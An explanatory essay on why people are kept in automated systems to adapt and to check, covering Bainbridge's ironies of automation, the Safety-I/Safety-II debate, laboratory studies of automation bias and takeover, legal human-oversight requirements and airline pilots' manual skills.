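# People in automated systems as a source of adaptability and as a check

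## Why people are kept in automated systems: adapting and checking

Automation means using machines to do work that people once did, including controlling other machines. Few automated systems run without people. Power grids, airliners, chemical plants and hospital software all have operators, pilots or clinicians who watch them and can step in. Organisations keep these people for two main reasons. Designers cannot foresee every situation, so somebody has to handle the ones they missed. This is the *adapting role*. Machines also make errors, so somebody has to notice them and stop or correct them. This is the *checking role*.

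### An operator in a chemical plant

An operator in the control room of a chemical plant might oversee a reactor in which two liquids react and give off heat. A computer reads the temperature and opens or closes a valve that lets cooling water into a jacket around the reactor. The operator chooses the target temperature, watches the displays and intervenes when needed. Engineers use the term *supervisory control* for setting an automated system's goals, watching it and intervening, without operating it directly.

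If an impurity in the raw material makes the reaction run hotter than the designers planned for, the operator adapts by slowing the feed until the vessel settles. If the temperature sensor drifts and reads too low, the computer closes the cooling valve when it should open it. The operator acts as a check by noticing that the pressure is climbing while the temperature reading stays flat, distrusting the sensor and stopping the feed.

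Plants differ in their *degree of automation*, which is how much of a task the machine performs, from gathering information to acting. The degree is low if a computer only sounds an alarm, and high if it reads the sensor, decides what to do and moves the valve. The operator's role also varies. An operator is *in the loop* if the computer needs the operator's approval to move the valve, and *on the loop* if the computer moves it unless the operator intervenes.

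Plants need people who can adapt because automated systems tend to fail badly outside the conditions they were built for, which is known as *brittleness*. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) describes it as a rapid fall in performance once events push a system past its boundary, the zone where its normal responses run out. The reactor's computer can hold the temperature steady until the cooling valve is fully open. After that it can't add any more cooling, a condition Woods calls saturation, and the temperature rises out of control. Woods calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch past the boundary by bringing in new resources and priorities. An operator provides this by giving up the night's production target and borrowing cooling water from the next unit.

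Woods relies on case studies, from emergency rooms to military history, which show how people extend what a system can handle but not how often they succeed. In these cases, people fill the gaps in a system so routinely that its managers overestimate how well it is designed, and may then cut the staff, time or spare capacity that kept it working.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The best-known account of how automation affects people in such jobs is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist then at University College London. She argued that the operator may become more important as the control system becomes more advanced, while the job becomes harder.

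The argument starts with designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. These designers can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so the operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody chose to suit a person's abilities. In a plant, the computer may run normal production and shutdown while the operator handles start-up and anything abnormal. The operator must also watch the computer and, when it fails, either take over or call someone more experienced.

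Operators need manual skill to take over from a computer. Bainbridge cited studies of process operators changing a plant's output from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments, and the output moved smoothly to the new level. With inexperienced operators, it swung back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. An operator who has spent a long time watching a computer run a reactor may therefore control it like a beginner. If the temperature swings, the operator may be unable to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction. People also usually take over because something has gone wrong, when the job requires more skill than usual.

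To take over and invent a response to the impure batch, the operator must also know how the reaction behaves. People build such knowledge by acting and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. They retrieve it easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. New recruits who have never run the plant by hand have a different problem, because they never developed the skill.

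The operator also needs a current picture of the plant. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technology, call this *situation awareness*, which means knowing what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to come next. Someone called suddenly to a failing reactor has to act before forming that picture. People who have been watching a system instead of operating it are also slower and worse at detecting problems and taking over. Researchers later measured this *out-of-the-loop problem* in laboratory experiments.

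Bainbridge thought that monitoring an automated process was in some respects impossible for a person. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore install alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Operators are also at risk of *automation bias*, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If the cooling jacket slowly clogs, the computer opens the valve a little further each day, and the temperature trace stays flat until the valve is fully open.

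The plant installed the computer because it controls the reactor better than a person can: it works faster, uses more measurements and applies more exact criteria. An operator cannot verify the computer's decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to run the process, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule the computer. This argument is strongest where checking would mean redoing the computer's calculation. It is weaker in the case of the drifting sensor, because anyone who knows how pressure and temperature move together can detect the error from an independent pressure reading.

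Bainbridge's remedies included a short period of manual control each shift, simulator practice where that was impractical, and automatic shutdown for processes that are cheap and simple to stop. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies. Bainbridge found it ironic that plants train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the largest investment in training.

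The paper is five pages of reasoning based on other people's studies, and it gives no rate at which any skill fades. Some of those studies found benefits from automation as well as drawbacks. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but that control was better with an autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth in abnormal environmental conditions but in more depth in aircraft emergencies, when the autopilot apparently freed them to think. Automation can help people adapt, at least if they still have the skill and would otherwise be overloaded.

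### How the roles conflict

The two roles compete for the operator's time, because operators get no practice at running the reactor while they are watching it. Bainbridge knew of one plant where the operators would switch the process to manual at night unless managers were present. Running it manually would have kept them in practice.

Rules are another source of conflict between checking and adapting. A manager who wants dependable checking will want every operator to follow the same rule, such as stopping the feed if pressure and temperature disagree by more than a set amount. Such a rule makes operators predictable and lets others see afterwards whether they did their job. But operators are also there to adapt when the rules no longer fit. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, described a double bind. People who stick to a procedure when events call for something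 else may cause harm and be blamed for inflexibility, while those who depart from it without full knowledge may also cause harm and be blamed for breaking the rules. Dekker argued that stricter enforcement makes this worse, because people then wait for more evidence before they adapt, and in an emergency they may not have time.

Dekker's main example is a passenger aircraft that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998. After smoke appeared in the cockpit, the co-pilot favoured a rapid descent and suggested dumping fuel early. The captain wanted to work through the smoke and fire checklists, told the co-pilot not to descend too fast and put off the decision about fuel. The fire spread, the aircraft became uncontrollable, and all 229 people on board died. The case illustrates the choice, but it does not show that the co-pilot's plan would have worked. Dekker points out that the crew did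 not know how badly damaged the aircraft was or whether they could land without dumping fuel.

Accident records may make departures from procedure look worse than they are. Dekker mentions a study for an aircraft manufacturer that named pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. A study of accidents alone cannot show how often the same deviations come before a safe landing, and Dekker cites other research suggesting that they are proportionally just as common on those flights. This is possible because a deviation that helps can look the same to an observer as one that does harm. In the reactor example, an operator who overrides the computer and opens the cooling valve by hand saves the batch if the sensor is wrong, but may spoil it if the sensor is right.

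### What both roles require

Adapting and checking both depend on knowledge of the process, which separates a good override from a bad one. The operator caught the drifting sensor by knowing that temperature should not stay flat while pressure rises. The idea of slowing the feed when the impure batch arrived came from the same understanding of heat and pressure. So although the two roles can compete for an operator's time, both can decline if automation removes the experience that builds this knowledge.

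People's abilities to adapt and to check may decline at different rates. Checking requires attention and a sense of what is normal, while adapting also requires a plan, the skill to carry it out and permission to try. A veteran back from a month's leave might improvise well but miss a slow drift in the readings, while a recruit might spot the drift but not know what to do next. Evidence that people still perform one role well is therefore weak evidence about how well they perform the other.

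### Two views of human variability

People do the same job differently from one day to the next, and safety researchers disagree about how to treat this variability. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) contrasts two approaches. Safety-I defines safety as having as few things as possible go wrong, and it treats people mainly as a hazard because they are the most variable part of the system. Safety-II defines safety as having as many things as possible go right, and it treats people as the source of the flexibility that makes this happen.

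Their case for Safety-II rests on how often work succeeds. Nobody can fully describe a complex workplace such as an emergency department, so its written procedures are always incomplete. If success depended on following them exactly, failure would be common. Yet most hospital care goes right, with failures affecting, by their estimate, between a few percent and 10 percent of hospitalised patients. They conclude that this is because staff keep adjusting what they do to the patient, the equipment and each other. The same adjustments sometimes end badly, so an organisation that tries to eliminate variability will also lose some of its successes.

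*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) restates this view and adds that designers imagine a worker who complies most of the time and becomes creative when necessary, although the creative part has barely any formal place in design. It describes anaesthetic teams who had to reconfigure a new patient monitor before every heart operation so they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure, and who came to call the result the "normal" screen. The outcomes of those operations alone would not have shown how much the staff were doing to make the monitor usable.

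Hollnagel and colleagues concede that the need for adjustment is likely to be small in well-engineered, well-understood systems, among which they count aviation, manufacturing and pharmaceutical production. Their argument is strongest for hospitals and doesn't automatically apply to a reactor in a chemical plant.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects the contrast. In *Safety III* (2020), she calls Safety-I a straw man that matches nothing in 40 years of experience in safety engineering. She writes that engineers already keep operators because operators can vary what they do, and that they would automate the job if a fixed procedure could describe all of it. Leveson and Hollnagel thus agree that people are there to adapt, but disagree about what makes adapting possible.

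According to Leveson, whether operators can prevent an accident depends on the design of the entire system. Even skilled and willing operators can help only if they can see the hazard while there is still time to act, have accurate information about the state of the system, and have some action available that works. In some incidents, an autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it could no longer do so, and the pilots learned of the problem too late to diagnose it. In an Airbus A320 accident at Warsaw, the computers treated the aircraft as still airborne after it had landed and blocked the reverse thrusters that the pilots needed. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, the tsunami flooded a basement that housed electrical equipment the operators depended on.

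Leveson also defends some limits on variability. A pilot once used the cockpit door lock to keep out a colleague and crash the aircraft, but the lock is still justified because it keeps out attackers, who are the more likely danger. Prescription software can prompt a doctor to confirm what looks like a lethal dose without forbidding it. Studying what usually goes right will not reveal that a practice is dangerous, because people can repeat it for years without an accident if the other conditions for one have not yet coincided.

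Leveson's argument about design is the stronger one, since even an ingenious operator cannot open a valve that is out of reach. But even with good displays and working controls, operators need to know what the readings mean and what to try, and Bainbridge argues that automation erodes this knowledge. So when people in an automated system fail to adapt, the cause may be lost skill, a design that gave them no chance, or both, and an accident report that records only the failure is not enough to tell which.

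### What laws ask of the person

Lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a human in the loop. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point to more than forty government policies that require human oversight or involvement, and complain that policymakers rarely explain what they want the person to do. They list nine possible roles. Two of them, the corrective and resilience roles, overlap with checking and adapting but don't match them exactly.

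| Role in the list by Crootof and colleagues | What the person is there to do | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective: error | Fix a result that is factually wrong | Checking |
| Corrective: situational | Adjust a result that is sound in general but wrong for this case | Checking and adapting |
| Corrective: bias | Counter a result that reflects a systematic bias | Checking |
| Resilience | Act as a backstop when the system breaks down | Adapting, if the person must improvise; checking, if the person only stops the system |

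The categories do not match exactly, because situational correction involves both checking and adapting. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor whose patient refuses transfusions has to notice that the estimate does not apply, which is checking, and then work out what to do instead, which is adapting.

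The other seven roles are to give reasons for a decision, to protect the dignity of those it affects, to carry responsibility, to show that somebody has done something about the risk, to slow the process down, to preserve a job, and to connect the system with its users. The roles require very different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision must understand it but doesn't have to be able to change it, and someone who is there to take the blame only has to be present. A person in any of these roles could satisfy a law that only requires a person to be involved.

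Even people assigned to check an automated system may do so poorly. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system, MIDAS, to accuse people of fraud and start taking money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong, as were 44 percent of those in which a human reviewer took part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure how much the reviewers helped.

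The European Union's AI Act is a larger example. Crootof and colleagues examined the 2021 draft, which required human oversight of high-risk systems to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They had to infer what roles the draft intended for humans, and settled on a mixture of correction and protecting dignity. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the obligations whose dates the Commission proposed to change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the final amendments are in force and postpone obligations for the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

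### When the machine adapts better

The reactor's computer follows fixed rules, so it needs an operator to handle the impure batch. Other systems have more *machine adaptability*, the ability to act suitably in situations they were not specifically programmed or tested for. An *AI agent*, an AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps with little human direction, may need a lot of this adaptability.

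Suppose the plant installs a controller that can recognise the impure batch and slow the feed by itself. The operator now meets fewer surprises, but those that remain are ones a more capable machine could not handle. By Bainbridge's reasoning, the operator gets less practice for harder problems. The controller is also harder to check. The old computer departed from its rules only when it malfunctioned, so unusual behaviour was a warning sign. When the new controller slows the feed, it may be responding sensibly to a bad batch or wrongly to a bad sensor. The operator faces the same puzzle that Dekker described for people who depart from procedure.

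This outcome is not inevitable, because the new controller might leave the operator more attention for difficult cases, as the autopilot seems to have done for pilots in emergencies, and simulator training might replace some of the lost practice. A record of how well the plant runs is not enough to tell, because a good controller can make up for an operator's weak skills. One useful measure is *unaided performance*, how well a person does the task without the automated help. The checking role needs a separate test that counts how many of the machine's errors the person catches. This test belongs in a simulator, since Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if someone deliberately made it fail more often. The adapting role is the hardest to test, because it involves handling situations nobody foresaw, and an examiner has to prepare the test situation in advance.

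As an automated system gets better at adapting, people may become less able to handle situations its designers did not foresee, less able to catch its errors, or both. Unless someone has measured each ability, nobody knows whether it has declined, even if the system as a whole performs well.

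## Laboratory experiments on watching and taking over from automation

Psychologists have tested in the laboratory whether people who watch a machine become worse at catching its failures and at taking over from it. They separate the two questions by choosing how the automation fails. They test watching by having the automation miss a fault without warning and measuring how many of these failures people notice. They test takeover by having it stop openly and give the whole task back, then measuring how quickly or accurately people work by hand. Watching belongs to the checking role, while takeover is only a small part of the adapting role, because participants get back a task they have already practised.

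Around the time Bainbridge was writing, Wickens and Kessel found that people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller. This is probably because someone at the controls notices when the system stops responding as it should, while someone watching has only the display.

### Missing failures while busy with other work

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants were supposed to catch those.

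The routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some participants, either high or low, while for others it switched between low and high reliability every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the changing one. Some of the constant routines had low reliability, so high reliability alone can't explain the difference. People seem to decide early how much attention a machine needs and revise that decision only if the machine's behaviour gives them a reason to.

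When people had only the automated routine to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. So the failures were easy to see, and people missed them when their attention was on other tasks. But the sessions lasted only 30 minutes, about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could watch a quiet display. An operator on a night shift with nothing else to do might still miss many failures.

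The failures were expected, since the participants knew that the routine could miss malfunctions and saw the same kind of miss repeatedly. The experiment shows that checking can decline within half an hour, but it did not test how people cope with something new.

### Losing track of the situation

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how people take over when an expert system fails. An expert system is software that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions. Participants used one for a navigation task, and the experimenters varied how much control the participants kept. When the system failed, participants with low situation awareness took longer to reach a decision on their own. Keeping more control over the decisions reduced the loss of awareness.

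Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people take in less when they follow someone else's decisions than when they make their own. Their participants had no competing task, so the kind of distraction that mattered in the 1993 experiment is a poor explanation here. However, the link between awareness and decision time is a correlation, and a slow decision can still be good. The automation failed without warning, but participants already understood the task they had to take over.

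### Combining the experiments

Single experiments of this kind are small, and their results often conflict. In 2014 a group of researchers statistically pooled 18 of them in a meta-analysis. Three of the group later defended it in a reply to critics that they co-wrote, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020). "DOA" stands for degree of automation. The lumberjack effect is their name for the idea that more automation improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails, just as taller trees fall harder.

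The meta-analysis ranked the versions of automation in each experiment from least to most automated. A version ranked higher if it did more within one stage of a task or covered a later stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The meta-analysis then calculated a rank correlation for each experiment, which is +1 if every step up in automation went with a higher score, −1 if every step up went with a lower score, and 0 if there was no consistent pattern.

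| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures show the direction of an effect and how consistent it is, but not its size, because the researchers ranked conditions only by whether the differences between them were statistically significant. A figure of −0.34, for example, doesn't mean that people lost a third of their skill.

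Takeover got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it, showed no clear pattern in three and tended to improve in one. Endsley and Kiris's experiment had some of the most negative results, at −0.84 for both takeover and situation awareness. But in Endsley and Kaber's dynamic control task (*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 1999), situation awareness tended to rise with automation (+0.60) and takeover hardly changed (+0.03).

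The loss appears to grow most at the step from analysing information to choosing an action. In the chemical plant, this is the step from a computer that reports a probable impurity to one that recommends slowing the feed, or slows it. Six of the experiments compared versions before and after this step. Their average correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for takeover. The researchers suggest this is because people remember and understand a situation better when they have to work out the action themselves.

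The −0.90 figure is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured takeover, and the same three researchers ran both. The general pattern is based on more data. Each step up in automation seemed to add some risk, so the pattern doesn't support the popular advice that a medium level of automation is safe.

### Experienced crews in a nuclear simulator

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that the results would carry over to experienced people doing complex work. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they re-examined four simulator studies of nuclear plant control.

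In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from cold start-up to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers expected operators to drop out of the loop, and they searched the performance data, recordings and interviews for moments when this had happened. They found 17 probable cases, but after process experts examined each one, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

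Another study, from 1998, raised doubts about the scale itself. Experts had sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting from technical records, such as how many controllers were active and for how long. They could get almost any ranking, depending on the formula. They argued that the amount of automation and the nature of the work are too closely tied to separate in a real plant.

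The remaining two studies, both from 2002, tested computer systems that guide operators through written procedures and can carry out some of the steps. The participants in the first were mostly engineers working alone, and they did routine work more efficiently with more automation. The researchers found no effect on their handling of failures, situation awareness or workload. The second study used licensed crews, and Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported it in full in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. The crews handled failures no worse with more automation, and their situation awareness rose, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

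Wickens and his co-authors replied with five objections:

- The procedure system never failed. A valve in the plant did, and the system went on helping the crew deal with it.
- The test of situation awareness asked crews how important various plant readings were, and a crew can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The crews' own ratings showed more out-of-the-loop trouble at higher automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
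- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning had answered some of this in advance, noting that similar methods had detected expected effects in other experiments at the same laboratory and that scores on the awareness test had changed with the scenario. In a separate exchange, they argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so results from one cannot be used to predict behaviour in the other.

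The objection about the valve matters most for the two roles. Operators are there to handle trouble like a stuck valve, so it is useful for a plant manager to know that crews with more automation coped no worse. But these crews had a working aid, so the study provides little evidence about whether they would have noticed the aid giving wrong instructions, or how they would have managed without it.

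The other studies of complex work don't settle the matter either. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed to one of the original 18, a study of 20 air traffic controllers, which found no significant loss at takeover. The controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. Balfe, in *Impact of Automation*, also studied a complex control environment and found that the highest level of automation gave the lowest workload, in both disrupted and normal periods, and the most consistent performance. That favours automation, but it doesn't measure what people can do when the automation stops. Wickens and his co-authors concluded that the question was still open.

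### The failures that experimenters stage

Part of this dispute is about what counts as a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers had never properly settled this, and that overly narrow or broad definitions limit what their models can explain. They used three aviation events to show how much a narrow definition leaves out. Real automation may enter a mode nobody expects, or hide a broken component by compensating for it. It may also work as its designers intended in conditions they never designed it for.

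Experiments rarely include that last case. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and sorted 93 of the staged failures into types, according to a later rejoinder by Skraaning and Jamieson. In 82 of them, the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Only two were what Skraaning and Jamieson call systemic failures, the group that includes automation working outside the conditions it was built for.

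The rejoinder also quotes the psychologist Shayne Loft, who describes a related flaw in studies that include his own. The automation in these studies usually fails a fixed number of times at random moments, so participants can learn only how often it fails. In aviation and defence, Loft had seen people learn which circumstances cause trouble and predict when they would need to step in. Laboratory experiments may therefore underestimate how well experienced people check automation.

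These experiments may also overstate how well people adapt, because a fault is no longer a surprise once participants have seen it. In the experiment with licensed nuclear crews, every scenario involved a valve that stayed open. The valve and the cause varied, but by the second or third scenario a crew could reasonably have been expecting a valve to stay open.

### Aids that are usually right

Besides missing something or ceasing to work, automation can give wrong advice, which can lead to automation bias. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues that shows how the form of the advice matters. Participants looked at a simulated battlefield, picked out the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to engage it. One version of the decision aid listed possible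 pairings with facts such as the distance between the units. The other versions ranked all the pairings, offered the best three or named only the best one.

Correct recommendations improved accuracy more than plain information did, and recommending a single best choice helped most. When the recommendations were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds, but not with plain information. People given only information still had to compare the options themselves, so a bad ranking could not mislead them.

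The drop was larger when the aid was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent of the time. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo called it a paradox of decision automation that people look less for errors as errors become rarer. Even the more accurate aid was wrong one time in five, which is poor by the standards of many products, so applying the result to an aid that is wrong one time in a thousand takes some extrapolation. The result also concerns wrong answers to a familiar kind of question, not situations that were new to the participants.

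*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. It affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals. The review linked this bias to attention, as with the missed malfunctions in the 1993 experiment.

Even a person who resists automation bias may add little to a very good aid. Suppose an aid is right in a fraction *r* of cases. The person corrects a fraction *c* of its wrong answers and mistakenly overrules a fraction *w* of its right ones. Together they are right in

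*r*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *r*)*c*

of cases, which beats the aid alone only if (1 − *r*)*c* is greater than *rw*. Take a person who corrects half of the errors and overrules 3 percent of the right answers. With an aid that is right 60 percent of the time, the pair reaches about 78 percent. With an aid that is right 95 percent of the time, the pair reaches about 94.7 percent, slightly worse than the aid alone. The person's skill is the same in both cases. If reliability also makes people less watchful, *c* falls and the result is worse.

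This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. An operator who spoils several batches by stopping the feed needlessly may still be worth having if they prevent one explosion.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list three possible goals of AI oversight, in order of difficulty. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones unchanged, well enough that the pair does better than either would alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* cites studies from 2019 to 2025 in which overseers missed errors or introduced errors and biases of their own. It also warns that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without real power to do so.

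An organisation can therefore meet one of these goals and miss another. A reviewer who catches half of an excellent aid's errors is a useful check, even if the two together are less accurate than the aid alone.

### Giving tasks back to the person

If people lose track because they have stopped doing the work, one answer is to give some of it back to them. *Adaptive automation* moves tasks between person and machine during operation. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues presented it as a way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing problems such as complacency and a weaker ability to return to manual control. The trigger can be an event in the mission, a drop in the person's performance, a physiological sign of overload or a model's prediction that the person will need help.

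A short period of manual work improved failure detection in one experiment. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used a flight simulation much like the one from 1993, in which participants handled tracking and fuel management while automation handled engine monitoring. For the first 40 minutes, every group was poor at detecting the automation's failures. Some participants then did the engine task themselves for ten minutes. After the automation took over again, they detected significantly more of its failures than before. This fits Bainbridge's suggestion that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. The experiment showed a benefit only for checking the automation, and only for kinds of failure the participants had already met. It is unknown whether ten minutes of manual control would help anyone deal with an unfamiliar emergency.

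Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also reported that adaptive automation improved overall performance and situation awareness, and balanced workload better, when people supervised several robotic vehicles in simulated reconnaissance missions. These are benefits to the joint system, and they don't show how well the operators would have managed without the automation.

Transferring tasks between a person and a computer creates its own problems. In the cockpit design that Ballas (1992) studied, the computer takes over one task when another becomes difficult, and the pilot resumes it when the difficulty eases. The state of the task has changed by then, so the pilot faces a small version of the out-of-the-loop problem. Critics have also argued that a system becomes harder to predict if it keeps changing who does what. And if the computer takes tasks away whenever the work gets hard, the person practises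 mainly the easy parts.

Despite its name, adaptive automation does not require a machine that can adapt to surprises. A reactor computer could hand the cooling valve to the operator for ten minutes every shift and still fail completely when an impure batch arrived. The controller that can detect the impure batch copes with the surprise but may never hand anything back. The experiments on returning tasks used automation with fixed abilities, so they do not show how well people check, or take over from, a machine that deals with most surprises before people notice them.

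## Airline pilots and the autopilot

An airliner's autopilot moves the controls for most of a flight. A flight management computer calculates the route, tracks the aircraft along it and starts each turn and descent. The two pilots program these systems, monitor them and take over when something goes wrong.

### How often crews step in

PARC/CAST (2013) gives figures from audits in which trained observers watch crews on normal flights. A working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and researchers wrote the report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and later researchers have relied on these figures. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had planned and programmed it. Bad weather was a threat on almost 60 percent of flights, and an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent.

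The working group defined a threat as anything that can complicate a flight and might reduce its safety margin. Crews regularly dealt with malfunctions by following checklists written for failures that somebody had foreseen. In rare cases, no checklist existed or several failures called for several checklists at once, and crews had to rely on their own knowledge and experience. Only these rare cases clearly belong to the adapting role, and the 20 percent figure doesn't show how many there were. Some interviewees feared that such cases were becoming more common, because manufacturers struggle to test every combination of failures in highly integrated electronics.

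Accident statistics leave out the flights on which crews succeeded. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA study by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), found that aviation's reporting systems record events that reduce safety but not the actions that preserve it. Pilots and controllers saw adjusting to routine disturbances as part of the job, so they had little reason to report it. The study compares this missing data with a wartime plan to put armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. Abraham Wald pointed out that the aircraft hit in other places had not come back.

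In *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook (2019) used a thought experiment to estimate how often flight crews intervene. Jets made about 244 million departures worldwide between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80 percent of the accidents, it contributed to about 310. If crews managed a malfunction on 20 percent of the flights that ended without an accident, they did so on about 48.8 million flights. The pilots' union ALPA, in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), gives the ratio as 157,000 interventions for every error-related accident.

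The calculation assumes that the audited flights were typical of jet flights worldwide and that crews had to act on every malfunction the observers recorded. It also uses the top of a 70 to 80 percent range for human error, from research that covered military as well as civil accidents. More seriously, many of the malfunctions might have done no harm if the crew had ignored them. The ratio is more useful as a break-even point. If more than one in 157,000 of these malfunctions would have ended in an accident without the crew's intervention, pilots prevented more accidents by handling malfunctions than their errors contributed to. Holbrook gives no estimate of that fraction.

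### Hand-flying and the thinking behind it

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had largely kept their ability to scan the instruments and move the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and doing mental calculations.

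Airline pilots keep flying, but automation does much of both kinds of work for them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same split in 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (abandoning a landing and climbing away) in a simulator. The experimenters varied which automated systems the pilots could use. A working 747 pilot sat in the other seat and carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

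The 16 pilots mostly flew well by hand, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) switched off. During arrivals, they strayed more than ten knots from an assigned speed on 7 of 48 occasions with both systems off and on 4 of 48 with the autopilot on, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had more trouble with the missed approach, straying from 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions. Crews also seem to find this manoeuvre hard on real flights. In the PARC/CAST audits, 98 percent of the climbs after an abandoned unstable approach exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flap setting.

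The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight management computer. None of the 16 practised it, and only one completed the whole sequence without a significant error. Seven flew well to one side of the point where the missed approach should begin, or announced it at least three nautical miles too early or too late. Three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. They had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. They still remembered how to use the equipment, since nearly all of them could tune a radio beacon and fly to it.

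The experimenters then disabled the warnings that normally point out a faulty instrument and introduced three faults.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Left the assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Airspeed wrong on every display | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

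A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. With the airspeed fault, all but one of the pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots resolved the problem after at most two warnings, and the other half had between four and thirteen.

These faults tested how well pilots act as a check, because no alarm flagged the wrong reading. The pilots were good at noticing trouble but less reliable at working out which instrument to believe before the faulty one misled them. Those who had practised dealing with puzzling readings in their airline's refresher training did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

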